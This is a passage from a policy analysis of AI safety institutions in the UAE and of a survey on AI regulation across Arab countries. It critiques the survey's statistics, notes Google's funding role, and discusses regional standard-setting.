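Most safety institutes belong to governments, but the UAE government would also own part of what its institute inspects, which creates a conflict of interest. If the institute found that a model on the Abu Dhabi campus readily helped users write malicious software, publishing the finding would warn the public but might also drive away G42's customers. The state would bear that loss, and it would also control the institute's budget.

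The arrangement has some merit, because an owner with a lot of money at stake has good reason to learn about faults early, just as a bank has good reason to employ internal auditors. A state institute could do that job well without publishing its findings. But the School wants other countries to adopt the institute's standards, and they will do so only if they believe it would publish unfavourable findings about Emirati companies.

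The UAE's record makes this harder. Ray and colleagues gave the country a middling score for governance. They found that its AI ethics guidelines had no means of enforcement and that its fast-moving institutions left less room for independent oversight. The study is unlikely to be biased against the government, since it was supported by Google, which runs AI training with the UAE.

A budget fixed by law, a right to publish without a ministry's permission, and joint tests with foreign institutes would all help. The School's summary of its case mentions none of these. It presents the state's investments purely as a strength and doesn't address the objection that they create a conflict of interest.

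### Security and the rest of safety

The brief's emphasis on security narrows what "safety" covers. Security means protecting AI from theft, attack and diversion, while safety also includes harm from systems that nobody has stolen or attacked, such as a hiring tool that rejects women. The School's summary mentions "safe, beneficial AI development" in general terms but omits several of GRASP's eight areas, including discrimination, misinformation and loss of control.

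The School had reasons for this emphasis on security. Safeguards on a model do little good if someone can steal it and remove them, and security has become more pressing since conflict broke out in the region in February 2026, when Iran threatened the UAE's AI infrastructure. The Americans also require it. An institute that helps the UAE keep its supply of chips will find funding more easily than one that checks whether software treats residents fairly, and the funding would probably shape its priorities. A focus on security alone may be too narrow even from an American point of view. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats transparency and accountability, as well as security, as features that could make the Gulf partnerships lasting models.

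G42 has since taken on part of the verification work itself, announcing a system to check where regulated chips are and who controls them, and to track their use cryptographically. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* links the system to assurances that the partnership requires. Such records could be hard to falsify, and they would show where a chip is and what it is running, but very little about whether the model is safe.

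In November 2026, the UAE joined two declarations that addressed different kinds of AI safety. The first was a French declaration on protecting children, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Six days later, the UAE signed a declaration with the United States and eight other countries against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

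### What the UAE set up

The UAE does not appear to have created a safety institute by early December 2026. The UAE Government's official statement of AI policy does not mention one. In support of its principle of "safety", the statement cites the country's Cybersecurity Council and the UAE's membership of a group of countries that back the G7's work on AI.

The UAE's nearest thing to a safety institute is the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which opened in Abu Dhabi in May 2026. The Cyber Security Council governs the lab and set it up with Cisco, Open Innovation AI and Emircom. The lab tests and certifies AI models, agents and applications for "security, safety and trustworthiness". Its intended users are government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*. There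 is no sign that the School's brief led to the lab.

The lab does some of what the School wanted, and on paper its remit extends beyond security. It is already running and expects to analyse tens of thousands of AI agents a year, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE Launches National AI Test and Validation Lab*. Even 20,000 a year would be about 55 a day, so most of the testing must be automated. Automated testing is better suited to checking for known faults than to researching new ones, and neither long-term research nor international coordination seems to be part of the lab's remit.

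The lab also lacks the independence an outside critic would want. A government council runs it, and its founding partners include companies that sell AI and security products to the kinds of organisation it serves. The lab could reduce some doubts about its independence by publishing its test methods and the number of systems that fail, including any owned by the state or the lab's partners.

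## AI rules in Arab countries and a voice in global governance

Many Arab companies deal with their governments' rules on data and AI, and with other countries' rules when they sell abroad. Salem and two colleagues at the School asked several hundred companies how such rules affect them. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the work. The researchers concluded that Arab countries need clearer rules that fit together better, and a larger role in writing global rules.

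Salma Alkhoudi, the project's head researcher, presented the first results in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. A report on the UAE followed in April 2025, the regional report in October 2025 and a policy roadmap in February 2026, according to the School's list of publications, *Future Government and Innovation*.

### Who answered

For the regional report *Bridging the AI Divide*, Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem surveyed 327 AI and digital companies in ten countries of the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). Six of these countries form the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The others are Morocco, Jordan, Egypt and Tunisia. The team also held workshops, policy roundtables and dozens of interviews.

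GCC companies made up 68.1% of the sample, so the regional averages mostly describe the Gulf. Egypt, the most populous Arab country, supplied about 19 companies, fewer than Bahrain's 28. Tunisia supplied about five, too few to support any conclusion about the country.

The authors acknowledge that the sample leans towards small start-ups that have used cloud computing from the start. This probably explains why 88% of companies said they had the skilled AI staff they needed, while only about a third rated the supply of such people in their country as good. A company that couldn't hire AI engineers would be unlikely to become an AI company and end up in the survey.

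### Conflicting rules, costs and benefits

Of the 327 companies, 31.5% had run into problems with inconsistent rules between MENA countries, 58.6% had not and 9.9% were unsure. These figures bear on regulatory interoperability, meaning how far a company that meets one country's rules can operate under another's without redoing its compliance work. For example, a Jordanian company that scores loan applications might process its data in Amman and then find that a bank in another country is not allowed to send customer data abroad.

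The 31.5% is a share of all the companies, though Alkhoudi and colleagues interpret it as roughly a third of "firms operating across borders". According to Digital Watch's transcript of the forum, Alkhoudi said that the vast majority of those answering no were too small to have tried expanding abroad. If three quarters of the 192 companies that said no had never tried, then 48 had expanded without trouble, compared with 103 that had met conflicting rules. About two thirds of the companies with experience abroad would then have had a problem. The real share is unknown, but it is probably well above a third.

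The authors also asked companies how current regulations had affected their AI work. The harms companies chose most often were higher operating costs (22.6%) and slower innovation (21.2%), while the top benefits were more secure and trustworthy AI (29.1%) and better access to markets (28.1%).

These figures don't show that more companies see benefits than harms. Companies could choose several answers, and the percentages seem to be shares of all the answers rather than of companies, although the authors refer to "respondents". The four benefits they mention add up to about 96%, and in 2024 Alkhoudi added two of the harms to get "over 36% of the responses". If companies chose many more harms than benefits, 22.6% of the harm answers could represent more companies than 29.1% of the benefit answers.

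The same problem affects the question about what governments should do, where the authors asked each company for its top three actions. Shares of companies would add up to nearly 300% across all the options. The four that the authors list add up to 90%, which fits shares of answers. If every company did choose three, the shares of companies would be three times as large:

| Request to government | Published figure | Share of companies, if each chose three |
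|---|---|---|
| More investment in AI research | 25.5% | 77% |
| Better AI education and training | 24.4% | 73% |
| Clear and supportive AI regulation | 22.3% | 67% |
| Financial incentives and tax breaks | 17.9% | 54% |

The authors write that nearly a quarter of companies want clear and supportive regulation to be a priority. On this reading, two thirds do, and the share would be about 45% even if companies chose only two actions on average. Demand for clearer rules is therefore probably much stronger than the authors realised.

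### Too many rules or too little certainty

Alkhoudi told the forum that the region "isn't suffering from over-regulation, it's suffering from regulatory uncertainty". To show what kinds of rules might come, she and her co-authors borrow a classification of four approaches from the World Economic Forum:

| Approach | Example | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | The EU's AI Act | Attention goes to the most harmful uses | Small companies may struggle to assess complex risks |
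| Rules-based | China's rules on generative AI | Companies know exactly what to do | Compliance can be expensive |
| Principles-based | Canada's voluntary code | Companies can choose their own methods | Practice varies and enforcement is hard |
| Outcomes-based | Japan's guidelines | Only measurable results count | It can be hard to hold anyone accountable |

Alkhoudi says that most MENA countries follow the principles-based approach. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) likewise found in *AI Governance in the GCC States* that Gulf governments relied more on national strategies and ethical principles than on binding law. Under such principles, a company may know that its hiring software has to be fair but not what evidence of fairness a regulator would accept.

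Several results support Alkhoudi's diagnosis. Most companies rated their regulatory environment near the middle of the scale, and few called it very restrictive. About 63% said that uncertainty about regulators' expectations limited their work on AI ethics to some degree. In addition, 133 respondents said they knew their country's AI regulations very well, but only 31 said so of data policies, which is odd because the region has data protection laws and few AI laws. The authors suggest that well-publicised national strategies explain the difference. If so, some companies may be mistaking these strategies for laws.

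Other results fit less well. Only 8% called uncertainty highly limiting, half the share that said the same of their budgets. Some companies also complained that current policy put certain ideas off limits, which is an objection to existing rules rather than to uncertainty. Higher costs could come from strict rules or unclear ones, since a company might hire a lawyer to deal with either.

The UAE's rules are among the region's clearest, so the country offers a rough test of Alkhoudi's diagnosis. In *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*, Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem found that the 81 companies they studied knew the rules well and mostly thought the rules supported trust and market access. The companies still complained of ambiguity and compliance costs, and wanted clearer laws specific to AI. The authors also point out that internet calls and virtual private networks remain costly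 or restricted in the UAE, which raises start-ups' overheads. This criticism of the School's own government is unusually direct, and it concerns restriction rather than uncertainty. Alkhoudi's diagnosis is therefore probably right for countries with few rules but incomplete for the UAE.

### Ethics measures that companies report

Most companies said they had only partly implemented AI ethics practices. About 35% had fully implemented data governance (control over the quality, origin and privacy of data) and 42% had done so partially. About 30% had fully implemented risk assessment and 43% had done so partially. Outside evaluation was less common, with 24.8% reporting full implementation and 11.6% none. Companies seem readier to write their own policies than to let an outsider check them, perhaps because outside checks cost more.

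The results on record-keeping are contradictory. In the 2025 report, 14.9% of companies kept no records of their AI systems' decisions and data, the largest share answering "none" for any measure. Roughly 85% had only partial records or were still developing them, which leaves almost no companies with full records. But in 2024 Alkhoudi said that full implementation was more common for record-keeping than for third-party evaluation, which would put it above 24.8%. The 14.9% figure is safer to use.

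The companies described their own practices, and nobody inspected their systems. Salem told the forum that some companies had been unwilling to discuss their problems with the researchers, so the survey may have missed some of the worst cases. A later study by the Dubai Future Foundation and IBM used a stricter standard and found that only 13% of organisations in the UAE applied comprehensive AI governance frameworks to all their initiatives, according to Dubai Media Office's *DFF and IBM global study shows UAE ahead of peers*. The two results are compatible, because a company can complete one measure without covering everything it does, but the lower figure better indicates how many organisations have AI under control.

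### What Google gains

The authors state that their findings don't necessarily reflect Google's views, but Google has taken part in presenting them. Martin Roeske, Google's director of government affairs for the region, sat on the 2024 panel that discussed the first results. In 2025 Salem and Alkhoudi presented the research to regulators at Google's London offices and called for closer regional alignment (Google, *Powering Responsible AI Policy Across MENA*, 2025).

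That recommendation suits Google because differences between national rules cost it money. They also cost start-ups money, but Google can afford the lawyers to deal with them. In *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership*, Google advises governments to adopt international standards so that rules don't fragment.

There is no sign that Google changed the results, and the authors criticise large technology companies, writing that a few companies control most AI platforms, data and patents. They also quote a founder who said that only people with a lot of capital and the freedom to travel could compete with foreign companies, even at home. But none of the four requests to government they report concerns the market power of foreign AI suppliers. The founder's complaint suggests that some companies would have chosen such a request if the survey had offered it.

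Fully independent checks are scarce. Stephens, who co-wrote the comparison of Gulf strategies with two others, works at the School, and Google also paid for Ray and colleagues' study of the UAE.

### Standard-takers and an "elite club"

Alkhoudi and colleagues link these companies' difficulties to their governments' small role in making international rules. They call many Arab states "standard-takers rather than standard-makers", meaning that these states have to work within frameworks others wrote. As evidence, they note that Egypt and Saudi Arabia are the only Arab countries to have formally adopted the OECD's AI principles, which more than 45 countries support. They ask whether the others have not done so because their AI industries are young, their values differ or they doubt the principles are useful, but do not answer.

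Counting signatures is a poor way to measure influence, because a government that signs finished principles is adopting a standard that others wrote. Adopting one can still be sensible. *AI Futures Arab Region* (Kenney, Awad and colleagues, 2025) describes three paths for the region: adapting global technology to local priorities, building AI rooted in local culture, and using AI for sustainable development. A country on the first path can save time and money by adopting foreign standards, but one that builds its own Arabic models has more reason to want a say in how others judge those models.

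As chair of the 2024 panel, Salem said that, in his view, some Arab countries had something to offer but no seat where others decided on AI safety, measurement, standards and ethics. He described global AI governance as "more of an elite club". He thought that senior officials often needed training before they could take part, and that language, access and money kept some countries out. Experts the team had interviewed gave a similar account. They said that international meetings were open to Arab states, but that often only one attended and other participants did not always take its contributions seriously.

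The panellists stressed different remedies. Nibal Idlebi of ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, thought the underlying problem was a technology gap, since the region mostly uses AI that others develop. She wanted the countries that could afford it, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE, to take the lead, and Arab states to form common positions with Africa and Asia. Earlier in the session, Gilles Fayad of the IEEE had pointed out that anyone can join his organisation's working groups, whose standards often end up in regulation. He added that people who don't contribute can't expect technology to reflect their values.

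Joining an open working group still takes staff time. A start-up with ten employees that sends an engineer for one day a week gives up 2% of its working time, whereas a company with 10,000 employees would hardly notice the same absence. Fayad is right that the groups are open, but Salem's points about money and language explain why few people from the region join. An audience member asked how far the global South had been involved in writing the rules at Google, UNESCO and the IEEE, and Fayad answered that the IEEE has chapters in every country. Having a chapter does not necessarily give a country any influence on the text.

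Roeske saw less urgency. He praised Gulf governments for waiting to see how people use AI before regulating it, and for "sandboxes", in which companies can try new technology under supervision. He advised governments to adapt existing laws first and to finish their data protection rules, since several countries had passed data protection laws without the regulations needed to apply them. These steps would reduce the uncertainty companies complained of but do little to give Arab states a voice abroad.

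Fayad's best argument was the example of the European Union, which he described as largely a consumer of AI. Europe gained influence through its data protection law, the GDPR, because companies everywhere had to comply if they wanted European customers. That worked because one law covered a very large market. Arab countries can't do the same while a company that meets one country's rules may have to start again in the next. The survey's finding on conflicting rules therefore also helps explain the region's weak voice in global governance.

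The experts Alkhoudi interviewed mostly doubted that a shared language or Arab identity was enough to unite governments. The richest states also have the least need to cooperate, since the UAE and Saudi Arabia can bargain with their money and data centres. So "elite club" describes the position of Somalia or Libya much better than that of the UAE. But acting alone is risky for rich states too. Pericas (2026), in a policy brief for the College of Europe, warns that American and Chinese investment is locking in infrastructure, standards and long-term dependence in parts of the region. Suppliers could end up setting a country's standards before its own regulators do.

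### The roadmap and the events of 2026

The School took up these themes in *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region* (2026), a roadmap for helping the region work well within existing frameworks and gain more power to shape future ones. It proposes clearer regulation, mechanisms for responsible AI and alignment across borders, along with support for infrastructure, skills, research, capital and intellectual property. These proposals closely match what the companies asked for. The School names no authors, and there is no record of Salem's role in the roadmap.

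Salem endorsed two more specific ideas in the UAE report. One is an independent AI ethics council to advise on aligning local, federal and global rules. The other is a regional framework, led by the UAE, through which MENA countries would align their AI policies and pool data. The UAE has the money and expertise to start such a framework. But other governments may hesitate to replace foreign standards with Emirati ones, so it would probably need shared leadership to attract many members.

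Arab countries can align their AI rules without adopting one shared law. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes several options, including common definitions and risk categories, and mutual recognition of rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the UN help countries agree on minimum documentation and templates for such recognition. Mutual recognition looks more realistic for Arab states than a shared law, because each could keep its own rules. But a regulator in Riyadh would want to see a company's records before accepting an approval from Amman, and more companies lacked record-keeping entirely than lacked any other measure.

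Agreement among the six GCC states would be even easier. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) urges them to coordinate their investment in computing power. A Gulf agreement on rules would help most of the companies in the survey, but it would leave out those in Morocco, Jordan, Egypt and Tunisia.

Salem's institution was active at international meetings in 2026, mainly on skills. In February, at the World Governments Summit, it launched an online course in Arabic on AI for government officials (School, 2026). The course addresses two of the barriers Salem had named, language and training. Six days later, the School (2026) reported on a workshop it had hosted as an official preparatory event for India's AI Impact Summit. The workshop dealt with retraining workers, and the School submitted the results to the summit. Salem used the occasion to describe his department's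 research, including its study of AI governance in ten Arab countries. His UN seat is on a committee that advises on public administration in general.

At Davos in January, UAE minister Maryam Al Hammadi said that AI may inform decisions but humans must remain responsible, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Participants at an Arab forum in July called for stronger AI governance and closer regional cooperation, MEA Tech Watch's *Arab Forum Calls for Accelerated Digital Transformation and Stronger AI Governance* reported. Neither statement gave companies a common rule they could rely on in more than one country.

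The most concrete step was Saudi Arabia's national framework for managing AI risks. The country's data and AI authority introduced it in July, according to LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia National AI Risk Management Framework Launched* (2026). The framework may well reduce uncertainty for companies there. But if each Arab government writes its own framework without regard to the others, companies will face more conflicting rules when they expand abroad, even if the rules at home are clearer.
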